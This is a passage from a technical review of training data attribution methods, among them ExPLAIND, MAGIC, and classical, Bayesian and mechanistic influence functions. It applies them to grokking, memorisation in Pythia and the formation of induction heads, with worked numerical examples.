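Eichin and colleagues conclude from this sequence that the middle layers first build a representation of the sums that works for all of them. The embedding and output layer then align with it, and test accuracy rises sharply. Nanda and colleagues describe three phases: memorisation, circuit formation, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what the network memorised. ExPLAIND also shows that weight decay dominates the last phase, but that the outer layers are still learning to use the new mechanism during it.

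The order of the layers may not hold in other settings. This network trained on about twice the share of possible sums used in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, with four times the weight decay. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to larger models and harder tasks.

#### Influence between examples becomes cyclic

Eichin and colleagues also examined how training sums influenced predictions through the output layer. They arranged the sums by a + b and added up the influence scores over 50 steps at a time. At every stage, each training sum had some effect on all predictions. Regular stripes then appeared on top of this background, which means one sum's influence on another depended on the distance between their answers.

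At first, influence was strong when the answers differed by a multiple of 2. Later, this cycle of 2 gave way to longer cycles. Near the end of training, two predictions had similar influence scores when their answers were close together on a clock face with 113 positions. When Eichin and colleagues fitted waves of many lengths to these similarities, the coefficient for a wave of length 113 was 0.112, and the next largest was 0.008.

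This is close to a direct view of a network moving from separate examples to shared structure. It is less useful for dating the move, because the paper first puts the earliest cyclic patterns around steps 450–500, before training accuracy was nearly perfect, but elsewhere describes them as emerging after memorisation. Either date is well before test accuracy reached 100%. The stripes are also visible only because the researchers arranged the examples by their sums, which someone who did not already know the rule would not know to do.

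#### Transplanting trained layers

To test whether the middle layers drive generalisation, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first MLP layer from the finished network into a new one whose other parameters were random. The new network generalised within 200 training steps, without the usual period of memorisation. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect. Layers copied from step 1,539 also led to rapid generalisation but slightly lower final accuracy, so the layers were apparently still improving at that step.

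The researchers then did the reverse, putting the embedding, second MLP layer and output layer from the finished network into earlier checkpoints. This raised accuracy by more than 15%, while other combinations of layers lowered it. The outer layers of the finished network could therefore use middle layers that were still developing.

The transplants are interventions, so unlike the scores alone, they support the causal claim that trained middle layers are enough to remove the delay. They don't show that only middle layers can do this. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) reports faster grokking after transferring the embedding from a weaker model. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a frozen embedding already trained on addition sped up grokking on expressions such as 2a + b. Any component that already represents numbers in a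 useful way may speed up grokking.

### Applying the method to language models

A complete record isn't feasible for a large language model. Eichin and colleagues instead used 37 saved checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they simulated one training step on a fresh batch of 3,072 text sequences and divided the resulting change in loss on unseen text among the model's components.

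Until about step 60,000, most of the reduction in loss came through the MLP blocks, at first in layers near the input and later in layers near the output. After that, the lower and middle layers gained relative influence, and the attention layers contributed more. Around the same time, weight decay in the output layer went from lowering the loss to raising it. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first builds basic representations and later learns to combine information from different parts of a text. They did not test this by intervening on the model or by comparing the shift with benchmark scores, so the shift isn't evidence that generalisation began at step 60,000.

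The scores closely reproduced the simulated changes in loss, which averaged −6.05 × 10⁻⁴, with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸, or about one part in 14,000. This checks the division of 37 simulated steps, but not of the real training between checkpoints. The 37 batches contain about 470 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the 4 trillion on which the model trained, so adding up their scores would not explain how the model reached its final loss.

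#### From copying to translating

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints, which gave them a denser record. When they asked the early model to translate single words, it often copied the original word or another word from the prompt. Copying sometimes works because some words, such as "incorrectamente", are the same in Spanish and Portuguese. After about 11 billion tokens, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, which requires something more general than copying.

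Körner and colleagues used ExPLAIND to look for the components behind each behaviour. For the same set of words, they measured the effect of simulated training text on the model's wrong copies and on the correct translations, then subtracted one from the other. They treated parameter groups that favoured the copies early on as candidates for promoting copying, and groups that later favoured the translations as candidates for suppressing it. They dated the transition itself from the model's translations, and the scores helped to locate it within the model.

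#### Memorisation in Pythia

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used the method to study how Pythia models learn to recite training text. They split each score into three factors:

change in loss on x due to z = −(sensitivity of x) × (size of z's update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the averaged gradient for x. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that gradient and z's part of the update. It is 1 when z's part lowers the loss on x as efficiently as possible and negative when it raises the loss.

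They counted a text as memorised if the final model could reproduce 32 tokens of it after seeing the 32 before. Then they inserted such texts into simulated training batches and measured how well each text's own update aligned with its own loss. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the alignment was:

- 0.3–0.4 for memorised texts that occur more than five times in the training data
- about 0.25 for memorised texts that occur five times or fewer
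- about 0.18 for texts the model did not memorise.

Updates from other training data tended to undo the memorisation of the frequent texts but had little effect on the rare ones. This may explain why the model needed many repetitions of some texts and only a few of others. Each group had only 32 texts, and the simulated updates left out AdamW's momentum because Pythia's developers did not release the necessary records. An intervention supported the scores. When the researchers altered a small set of parameters that had been influential early in training, mostly in the lower layers, the final model lost its memorised texts.

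Much of this memorisation happened while the model was still learning basic grammar, or earlier. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised texts. Its score on a grammar benchmark first levelled off at about the same time.

### Why an exact sum is not a counterfactual

We can know how much each example contributed to a training run without knowing what would have happened if it had been left out. Suppose a network has one parameter θ, which is also its output. Training examples A and B are identical, and each moves θ halfway from its current value to 1. Starting from 0, A moves θ to 0.5 and B then moves it to 0.75. A contributed 0.5, but leaving it out would lower the final output by only 0.25, because B alone would move θ from 0 to 0.5.

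| Example | Score in the exact sum | Fall in final output if removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A and B together | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The scores correctly add up to 0.75, but A's score is twice the effect of removing it. Without A, B would have started from 0 and made a larger move, replacing half of what A had contributed. The exact sum uses the move B actually made, so it leaves out this adjustment. The formula of Wang and colleagues includes it by multiplying A's effect by 1 − ηh, which is 0.5 here, at the next step.

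Methods that divide a prediction among the features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, have a similar gap. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, without strong additional assumptions, scores can add up to a model's output and still be no better than guessing at predicting how the model would behave on a changed input. The theorems don't cover training data, but they show that adding up correctly is a weak guarantee.

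#### Predicting the effect of removing data

Eichin and colleagues tested how well their scores predict the effect of removing training data. For each of several subset sizes, they retrained the digit classifier on 1,000 random subsets of its data and compared the retrained models' outputs with those the scores predicted. They measured the agreement using the linear datamodelling score, a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and close to 0 for random ones.

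On the cat and dog images, where Eichin and colleagues removed half the data, ExPLAIND scored 0.06, and TracIn and TRAK both scored 0.05. On the digits, ExPLAIND was close to TracIn, and TRAK was generally better than both, except at the smallest removal, where ExPLAIND scored highest. They call this the leave-one-out setting, although it removes about five images (0.1% of 5,120). ExPLAIND's lead there fits the example of A and B, because the rest of training adjusts less when fewer images are removed. For larger removals, exactness brought no clear advantage.

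Eichin and colleagues describe the scores as "inherently statistical and not causal". They argue that the pruning results show the scores can predict some counterfactual behaviour of parameters, but they call the results for training data less promising.

They also point out that the test may be a poor match for the method, because it concerns the average training run and their scores describe a single run. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) try to predict the behaviour of a single run, and fix the random seed so that runs differ only in which examples are removed.

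Their method, also called MAGIC, computes how the final loss would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight, following the effect through every later update. When they removed random 1% subsets of the data, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the true losses of an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97.

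MAGIC is also exact, but it calculates a different quantity. In the example above, it gives A and B 0.25 each, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either one. Those scores add up to only 0.5, so they don't account for the final output of 0.75 or predict the effect of removing both. MAGIC also takes a lot of computation. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for every prediction of interest.

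#### Effects that pass through later training

AdamW is another reason an example's score differs from the effect of removing that example from training. Removing an example changes the scale that AdamW applies to each parameter, which changes how far all the other examples move that parameter. ExPLAIND uses the scale from the original run and doesn't credit any example for its effect on that scale.

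*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the optimiser matters when predicting the effect of removing an example from one training step. It compares the method of Wang and colleagues, which assumes plain gradient descent, with a new version that follows AdamW, including its changing scaling of updates. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested, the new version raised the correlation between predictions and actual retraining from 0.37 to 0.73. For a small image network at a learning rate ten times higher, the correlation rose only from 0.015 to 0.09. Most of the remaining error came from treating the effects on later steps as linear, and this error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining.

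*Learned, Then Lost* measured such an effect directly by giving otherwise identical GPT-2 models different short passages at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage gave its tokens about 4% higher probability on average than models that had seen the other one. By the end of training there was no detectable difference for either passage, although for one of them the test could easily have missed an effect of the original size. An exact sum would still credit the passage with the improvement at step 200, and would assign the later forgetting to other examples or to weight decay. The sum would accurately describe the training run, but the passage's score would not measure its effect on the finished model.

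Following an effect through a long training run is also difficult in practice. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models learning arithmetic. Over the full 30,518 steps of an 86-million-parameter model, the calculated effects grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting this growth produced usable numbers, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17–0.22, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

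The method worked much better over windows of 100 steps. Lee and colleagues tested a larger model before, during and after it learned to solve a new type of problem, and found that the method's scores had correlations of 0.86–0.99 with the results of retraining from the same checkpoint. A simple dot product of gradients at one checkpoint had a correlation close to zero. However, the ranking of individual pieces of training text was almost unrelated to the ranking in runs with other random seeds or settings. A score that correctly predicts what an example did in one run may therefore be of little use for predicting its value in another.

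## Why can the same example help at one stage and harm at another?

The effect of a training example on other inputs depends on what the model still gets wrong. Suppose a network has to predict three features of an animal: whether it moves, whether it has fur and whether it has feathers. The correct answers are (1, 1, 0) for a dog and (1, 0, 1) for a sparrow. With a squared-error loss, the dot product of the two examples' gradients in the output layer is

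[error on dog · error on sparrow] × [representation of dog · representation of sparrow]

where an error is the correct answer minus the prediction, and a representation is the vector that enters the output layer. If the network represents the two animals in a similar way, the second factor is positive, and the sign depends on the errors:

| What the network predicts for both animals | Error on dog | Error on sparrow | Dot product of errors | Effect of training on dog |
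|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | Helps sparrow |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | Harms sparrow |

At first, the network learns from the dog example that animals move, which is also true of sparrows. Once it has learned this, training on the dog mainly makes it predict more fur and fewer feathers, which makes its answer for the sparrow worse.

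*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks learn in stages and that researchers should measure influence separately at each one. This requires a definition of influence that works at every checkpoint, which the standard formula does not provide.

### The classical formula at unfinished checkpoints

The classical influence function estimates how a fully trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more in the loss:

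influence of z on z′ = −g(z′) · H⁻¹g(z)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. From here on, a negative influence means that z helps, because giving z more weight lowers the loss on z′, and a positive influence means that z harms. This is the opposite of the leave-one-out formula, where a positive value meant that z helped.

With a single parameter, the formula becomes −g(z) × g(z′) / h, where h is the curvature. If both gradients are 1, a curvature of 0.5 gives an influence of −2, and a curvature of 0.01 gives −100. A curvature of −0.01 gives +100, and a curvature of zero leaves the influence undefined. So when curvature is close to zero, a tiny change in it can turn a very helpful example into a very harmful one, even if the gradients stay the same.

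A neural network's loss has almost no curvature in many directions. For example, if a network with two parameters outputs a × b and the correct output is 1, then (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and countless other settings are equally good. These settings form a curve along which the loss does not change, so the Hessian has no inverse there. Statisticians call models with this property singular.

Influence functions are even less reliable when training stops before it has finished. The model isn't at a minimum, so the curvature may be negative in some directions, and further training would change the parameters even if the data stayed the same. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) identifies unfinished training as one of the three main reasons influence functions fail to match leave-one-out retraining. The others are that retraining starts from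 fresh random parameters and that the formula usually includes a correction called damping.

Damping adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used a constant of 0.01 for an image network that had not converged after 500,000 iterations. In the one-parameter example, a constant of 0.1 changes the scores of −100 and +100 to about −9 and −11, respectively. The damped scores are stable but depend heavily on the constant.

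*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains another common remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that never has negative curvature. Bae and colleagues found that, with both corrections, the formula accurately estimates a different quantity, the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and predictions close to those at the checkpoint. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* also derives influence functions as a limit of following the training process, without assuming that the loss has a simple bowl shape. Classical scores can therefore be informative in neural networks, but a change of sign between two checkpoints taken before training is finished is hard to interpret if it depends on the damping.

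### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian influence function avoids the inverse Hessian. It considers many parameter settings near a checkpoint and gives more probability to those with a lower training loss. Influence is then

influence of z on z′ = −covariance of (loss on z, loss on z′)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together from one setting to another, their covariance is positive, the influence is negative, and z helps.

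To see why a covariance measures the effect of an example, suppose there are only two settings, A and B, with equal probability:

| Setting | Loss on z | Loss on z′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 |

The average loss on z′ is 3, and the covariance is 1, so the influence is −1. If the weight of z increases by 0.1, the probability of setting A rises from 50% to about 55%, because A has the lower loss on z. The average loss on z′ then falls from 3 to 2.9. This change of −0.1 equals the added weight times the influence.

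A real network has too many possible settings to list, so researchers sample some of them. They start at the checkpoint and take many small steps. Each step combines the gradient of the training loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise. Along the way, they record the losses on the examples of interest. They can also restrict the steps to the parameters of certain components to measure influence through those components only.

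The calculation works at any checkpoint, even for examples the model has not yet seen. For those, it measures how the model would respond if they were added to the training data. Unlike TracIn and ExPLAIND scores, which describe what an example contributed during training, the result describes how sensitive a checkpoint is to an example.

The Bayesian influence function does not remove every arbitrary choice. Kreer, Wu and colleagues introduced the version for single checkpoints in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They show that near a bowl-shaped minimum it is approximately the damped classical formula, with the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint replacing the damping constant. Away from such a minimum, the covariance also includes effects that the classical formula leaves out.

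Its accuracy depends on the setting. For a small image classifier, it predicted the results of retraining about as well as the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. For a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million parameters, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with the retraining results, compared with 0.22 for that approximation and 0.20 for a plain dot product of gradients. Kreer and colleagues tried many sampler settings, and 0.11 was the best score they found.

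The two methods can also differ on whether an example helps. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated some pictures of oranges as helpful, while the classical approximation rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right. Oranges may make a model better at recognising fruit in general but worse at telling one fruit from another, and the sampler settings may determine which effect dominates. Whether an example is rated helpful or harmful can therefore depend on the scale of the measurement as well as the stage of training.

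### A model divided between two solutions

Lee, Smith and colleagues base their predictions on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Hessian has no inverse. The theory concerns Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to every possible parameter setting and update these probabilities as more data arrives, rather than adjusting a single setting step by step.

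For a region of settings around one solution, the theory gives a quantity called the free energy:

free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the solution, and λ is a measure of its complexity. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Since n grows much faster than log n, simple solutions win when there is little data, and accurate ones win when there is a lot. Compare a simple solution that has a loss of 0.11 and a complexity of 2 with a more complex one that has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 5:

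| Training examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 123.8 | 134.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,118.4 | 1,046.1 |

The two are equal at about 2,300 examples. Around that point the learner switches from one solution to the other, and for a while both have substantial probability.

During the switch, the covariance between two losses has two sources. Losses vary together among the settings within each solution, and they also differ between the solutions. A standard result in statistics, the law of total covariance, separates the two. If the old solution has probability p and the new one has probability 1 − p, then

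covariance = p × (covariance within old) + (1 − p) × (covariance within new) + p(1 − p) × d(z) × d(z′)

where d(z) is the difference between the average losses on z under the two solutions, and d(z′) is the same difference for z′.

Suppose the covariance within each solution is −0.2, so z normally harms z′. The new solution lowers the average loss on z by 2 and the average loss on z′ by 1. When the probability is evenly divided, the last term is 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, which raises the covariance to +0.3:

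| Probability of new solution | Covariance | Influence | Effect of z on z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | +0.20 | Harms |
| 10% | −0.02 | +0.02 | Harms slightly |
| 25% | +0.175 | −0.175 | Helps |
| 50% | +0.30 | −0.30 | Helps most |
| 100% | −0.20 | +0.20 | Harms |

Giving z more weight now helps z′ because it makes the new solution more probable, and the new solution is better for both. If the new solution were better for z but worse for z′, the last term would be negative and z would become more harmful during the switch.

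Lee, Smith and colleagues draw two predictions from the formula. First, influence can change sign, either temporarily, as in the table, or permanently if the covariance within the new solution differs from that within the old one. Second, influence can peak during a switch. The peak should be largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so those examples would show what the model is learning.

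The derivation assumes that the sampled settings cover both solutions, but in practice the sampler stays close to one checkpoint and may never reach the other solution. A measured peak may therefore reflect changes around a single solution, which the formula allows for but does not predict in detail.

### The dog and the sparrow

To test the predictions, the researchers used a small dataset that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli introduced in 2019. It describes eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine, using 15 features. The network receives each living thing as a separate symbol and has to predict its features. It has two layers and no nonlinear functions, so its training can be solved mathematically.

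The network learns the broadest distinction first, between animals and plants. It then separates mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Each distinction corresponds to a pattern in the data with a strength s, and the network's own version of that pattern grows as

a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a(0))

where a(0) is its small starting value and τ sets the time scale. The curve stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to s. If a(0) is 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 reaches half its final value at about 1.9τ, and a pattern of strength 1 does so at about 3.5τ. Stronger patterns therefore come first, and each one arrives in a fairly distinct stage.

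While the network learns to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helps "sparrow" and harms "pine". When the network begins to separate mammals from birds, "dog" starts to harm "sparrow", and the harm peaks as the network's representations of mammals and birds split apart. The influence of "dog" on "cat" changes in the same way later, when the network learns to tell the two apart.

The researchers calculated these curves with the Bayesian influence function, by working out mathematically how the solution changes when one example loses a little weight, and by retraining the network without "dog". All three methods gave similar curves. The Bayesian method's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers displayed results from the sampler settings that best matched retraining. But the mathematical result and the retraining did not depend on those settings, and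 damped classical influence functions showed similar changes.

The researchers also removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 epochs, and measured how the loss for "cat" changed during each removal. Removing "dog" around epoch 3,000 did the most harm, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. The most sensitive period for "sparrow" came earlier. These experiments show immediate causal effects, but the researchers did not measure how much of each effect lasted until the end of training.

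The toy network shows that influence can change sign as a model learns finer distinctions, but this reversal alone doesn't confirm singular learning theory's Bayesian account. The mathematical solution describes ordinary gradient descent, and the three-feature example at the start of this section shows the same reversal without using probabilities over parameter settings.

### Brackets and repeated text in Pythia

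Lee, Smith and colleagues measured influence between individual tokens in language models, using checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They drew 600 short sequences from the Pile, sorted the tokens into classes, and averaged the influence between classes. The classes included opening and closing delimiters (such as brackets), parts of words, and tokens that complete a repeated pattern. They used correlations instead of covariances to make checkpoints easier to compare, and left out pairs of identical tokens because these could have produced high scores without any shared structure.

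As a check, the researchers tried to predict each token's class from the 30 tokens with the strongest influence on it. By the end of training, the predictions were better than chance for every class, so the influence scores at least partly reflected how tokens function in a text.

Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but they soon began to harm each other, and the harm grew as the model learned to tell them apart. This resembles what happened to "dog" and "sparrow", although no one retrained Pythia to confirm it.

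Tokens that complete a repeated pattern, called induction tokens, behaved differently. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, "Dalloway" is a good guess for the next token. Attention heads called induction heads make such predictions by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting what followed it. The influence between induction tokens changed direction at about step 128. The tokens then helped each other increasingly until about step 30,000, when the effect began to weaken. Earlier research on Pythia had found a similar rise and decline in its induction heads.

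#### A closer look at induction

Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly how this change happened, so the researchers trained their own model of the same size and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They tested it on artificial sequences in which the first half was random tokens and the second half repeated them. No two sequences shared any tokens.

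The correlation between losses on the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly while the induction heads were forming, then peaked and levelled off. The correlations between random halves, and between random and repeated halves, stayed low.

This is unusually clear evidence that the model went from treating examples separately to using their shared structure. The sequences had only the repetition in common, so the model could not have linked them by memorising particular tokens. But the influence signal did not provide early warning of the change, because the researchers' scores for how strongly each attention head performed induction began to rise just before the correlation did.

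### Giving examples more weight at different times

If influence shows when a model is ready to learn from certain data, extra weight on that data should help most when its influence is most favourable. Lee, Smith and colleagues tested this with a transformer of 3 million parameters, trained for 15,000 steps on text from the Pile. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps, beginning at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. Every run had the same starting parameters and data order.

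In the run without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000 and their scores peaked at around step 9,000. The influence between induction tokens became gradually more favourable over the first 2,000 steps and then improved faster. The effect of extra weight depended on its timing:

- **Before step 2,000.** It delayed the formation of induction heads or prevented it.
- **Steps 2,000 to 2,500.** Learning was similar to that in the normal run, although the scores stayed high for longer after their peak.
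- **Steps 4,000 to 4,500 and 5,000 to 5,500.** Induction scores rose sharply while the extra weight was in place, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

These interventions show that the same data can speed up or disrupt the formation of a component, depending on when the data are given more weight. They are weaker evidence that influence can identify the right moment to add that weight. Influence became more favourable throughout the period when the researchers intervened, so a rule that later is better would have made almost the same predictions. An intervention after the heads had formed would have helped to distinguish the two. The researchers also used only one set of starting parameters.

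*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) provides independent evidence that timing matters. The researchers first used a reference run to find when a model learns each group of examples. They then trained models with 10 percentage points of the sampling probability moved to one group from examples that the reference model had learned early. Training sped up when the extra examples were ones the model was currently able to learn, and the most useful group changed as training went on. Examples the model could not yet learn had about the same effect as noise, and those it had already learned helped little.

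### Effects that cancel out

A method that adds up influence over training can hide these reversals. Suppose "dog" changes the loss on "sparrow" by −0.5 while the network learns about animals in general, and by +0.4 while it learns to separate mammals from birds. The total is −0.1, so "dog" appears to have little effect on "sparrow". Another example that changed the loss by −0.1 once and had no other effect would get the same score.

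Lee, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a score totalled over training may accurately describe an example's cumulative effect. But it does not show which stages the example helped or held back. That requires a separate total for each stage, like those the Dynamic Influence Tracker keeps for chosen windows of training.

Averaging over a class of examples can hide opposing effects in the same way. In Pythia, opening and closing delimiters harmed each other on average, but opening and closing curly brackets came to help each other. The same was true of square brackets and of angle brackets, but not of parentheses.

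The arithmetic experiments in *MathaMAGICal* show that average scores can be misleading. The training data was half web text and half arithmetic written in four formats. Just as a model began to solve a new type of problem, examples with fully worked steps were 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of scores as in the data overall, and 2.4 times as common among the most harmful 5%. Yet the average score for each format was small and changed sign from one period of training to another.

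The model still depended on the worked examples. When the researchers removed them and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. This may be partly because the test problems used the same format as the worked examples. A change of sign in a class average, such as the one for Pythia's delimiters, may therefore reflect a small shift in the balance between large opposing effects.

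### From Bayesian learning to real training

Singular learning theory concerns Bayesian learners, but optimisers such as AdamW follow a single path through the parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but says its link to stages in ordinary training is conjectural. Lee, Smith and colleagues call this the main theoretical gap in their work.

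One way to narrow the gap is to change something at a checkpoint, let training continue and measure the response. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) did this with transformers learning addition modulo 97, tripling the weight decay for 200 steps and comparing the test loss with that of an otherwise identical run. After 500 steps, the response was reproducible for each checkpoint, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 means that repeated continuations agree perfectly. A similar experiment that changed the weight of training examples could test directly whether the sampled influence at a checkpoint predicts how those examples affect later training.

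Even an accurate peak in influence may not mark the start of generalisation. The extra term in the covariance depends only on how much the losses differ between two solutions. If a model switches to a solution that memorises both z and z′, both losses fall, and influence can peak as it would if the model had learned a general rule. Results from the toy network cannot distinguish these cases, because it trained on all eight living things and had no unseen inputs to generalise to.

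Choosing z′ from a test set would make a peak easier to interpret, because the extra term would be zero unless the new solution changed the loss on an input outside the training data. However, the test loss would reveal the same change with less computation, so influence would be useful as a warning only if it changed earlier. In the formula, the extra term is largest when the switch is half complete, although the sign in the worked example changes when the new solution has only 11% of the probability. Lee, Smith and colleagues did not apply their method to a network that grokked, where memorisation and generalisation happen far enough apart in training to show which of them a peak accompanies.

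## Which training examples build a particular attention head?

The methods described so far measure how a training example affects the loss on other inputs. If researchers know what a component does, they can instead measure how an example affects the component's ability to do it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan (ICML 2026), introduces such a method and uses it mainly to find which texts produce induction heads.

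Induction heads suit this kind of study because they form abruptly and apply a general rule, continuing a sequence the way it continued before. According to Barez and colleagues, they appeared between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training in the language models that Olsson and colleagues examined in 2022. Until then, the models gained nothing from having seen the same sequence earlier in a text.

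### Scoring examples by their effect on a head

An attention head has four matrices of parameters. The query and key matrices set how much attention each position pays to the others, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Chen, Luo and Pan restrict the classical influence function to these matrices and replace the loss on a test input with a score, f, for how well the head does its job:

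influence of z on the head = −g(z) · H⁻¹g(f)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z, g(f) is the gradient of the score, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. All three are taken with respect to the head's parameters only. A higher score means a stronger head, so a positive influence now means that z strengthens the head.

Suppose the head has a single parameter, and the loss has a curvature of 4. If the gradient of the loss on training example z is −2 and the gradient of the head's score is 3, the influence of z on the score is −(−2 × 3) / 4 = 1.5. Raising the weight of z by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.015.

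To score an induction head, the researchers use sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats. At each position, an induction head should predict the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The researchers measure how much the head's output directly favours that token, add up these values across the sequence, and average the totals over many sequences. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by memorising common phrases.

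The researchers also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads rely on these heads, which are in earlier layers. A previous-token head marks each position with the token that came before it, so an induction head can find a position marked with the current token and copy the token there. The score for a previous-token head is the average attention it pays to the preceding token in random sequences. This score depends only on the query and key matrices, so the influence calculation leaves out the value and output matrices.

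### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian is the difficult part of the formula. In the smallest Pythia model, one head's query and key matrices have 8,192 parameters in total, so their Hessian has more than 67 million entries. Chen, Luo and Pan approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), as Grosse and colleagues did.

EK-FAC starts from two much smaller tables. One records how the inputs to the matrices vary together, and the other how the error signals at their outputs vary together. For this head, the tables have 128 × 128 and 64 × 64 entries, about 20,000 in total. Multiplying them together gives an estimate of the whole Hessian, assuming the inputs and error signals are independent.

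That assumption is often inaccurate. The estimate usually gets the main directions of curvature roughly right but misjudges its strength along each one. EK-FAC keeps the directions and re-estimates the strengths from the gradients of individual examples. This correction may not matter much in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out because it did not clearly improve their results.

Chen, Luo and Pan treat the query and key matrices as a single block because together they determine attention. They calculate influence through the value matrix and the output matrix separately and add the results. The total therefore omits some of the interaction between where a head attends and what it copies.

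### Deleting and repeating influential examples

To test the rankings, the researchers retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They identified when each head formed, then scored every training sequence from around that time. They either deleted the top-ranked sequences, by blocking their gradients, or repeated them at a chosen step. Otherwise they followed the original Pythia settings, including the data order and random seeds.

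These were the settings for repeating examples that influence induction heads:

| Model | Examples scored | Examples repeated | Step at which they were added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| Pythia-31M | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 800 |
| Pythia-70M | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| Pythia-160M | 819,200 | 100,000 | 600 |

According to the paper, the interventions involved at most 10% of the examples, but the 100,000 repeated for the largest model come to 12%. In the deletion experiment on that model, the researchers removed 80,000.

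Deleting the top-ranked examples delayed or weakened the formation of both kinds of head, while deleting the same number at random had little effect. Repeating the top-ranked examples made the heads form sooner than repeating random ones did. These results are direct evidence that the method finds examples that affect how a head develops.

Deleting or repeating examples changed how quickly the heads developed, but they eventually reached scores similar to those of heads trained on the unaltered data. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the deleted examples as necessary for the head's development, which is too strong if the head forms without them.

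Repeated phrases alone do not explain the result. As a stricter control, the researchers used texts that had the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the top-ranked texts and were similar in subject and predictability. Adding these texts had less effect than adding the top-ranked ones. Ranking examples only by their effect on where the head attends also worked less well, so it seems to matter whether an example improves what the head copies too.

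The main results use an attention score, which shows whether the head attends to the right place but not whether this helps the model. As a check, the researchers switched off the head in Pythia-14M and measured how much less the model favoured the correct token. This measure put the intervention runs in the same order as the attention score did.

### What the influential examples contain

In Pythia-14M, the top-ranked examples included XML files with long encoded strings, computer code, LaTeX formulas and a database of university courses whose entries were almost identical. One example repeated the letters "Aczg". These examples give a model many chances to learn to copy from earlier text, though a person might discard some of them as junk.

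Chen, Luo and Pan give a mathematical reason for this, using a simplified head. The change to the query matrix that most improves the head's attention is proportional to

(representation at the correct position) − (average representation, weighted by current attention)

When the head spreads its attention widely, the difference is large, and text with many repeated tokens can push the parameters in that direction. Once the head attends only to the correct position, the difference is zero. This suggests that repetitive text has less effect on a head that already works.

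Among training examples with positive influence scores, the top 10% account for up to half of the total influence, and the rest comes from small contributions by the other 90%. Some examples have negative scores and work against the head, but the positive scores outweigh the negative ones.

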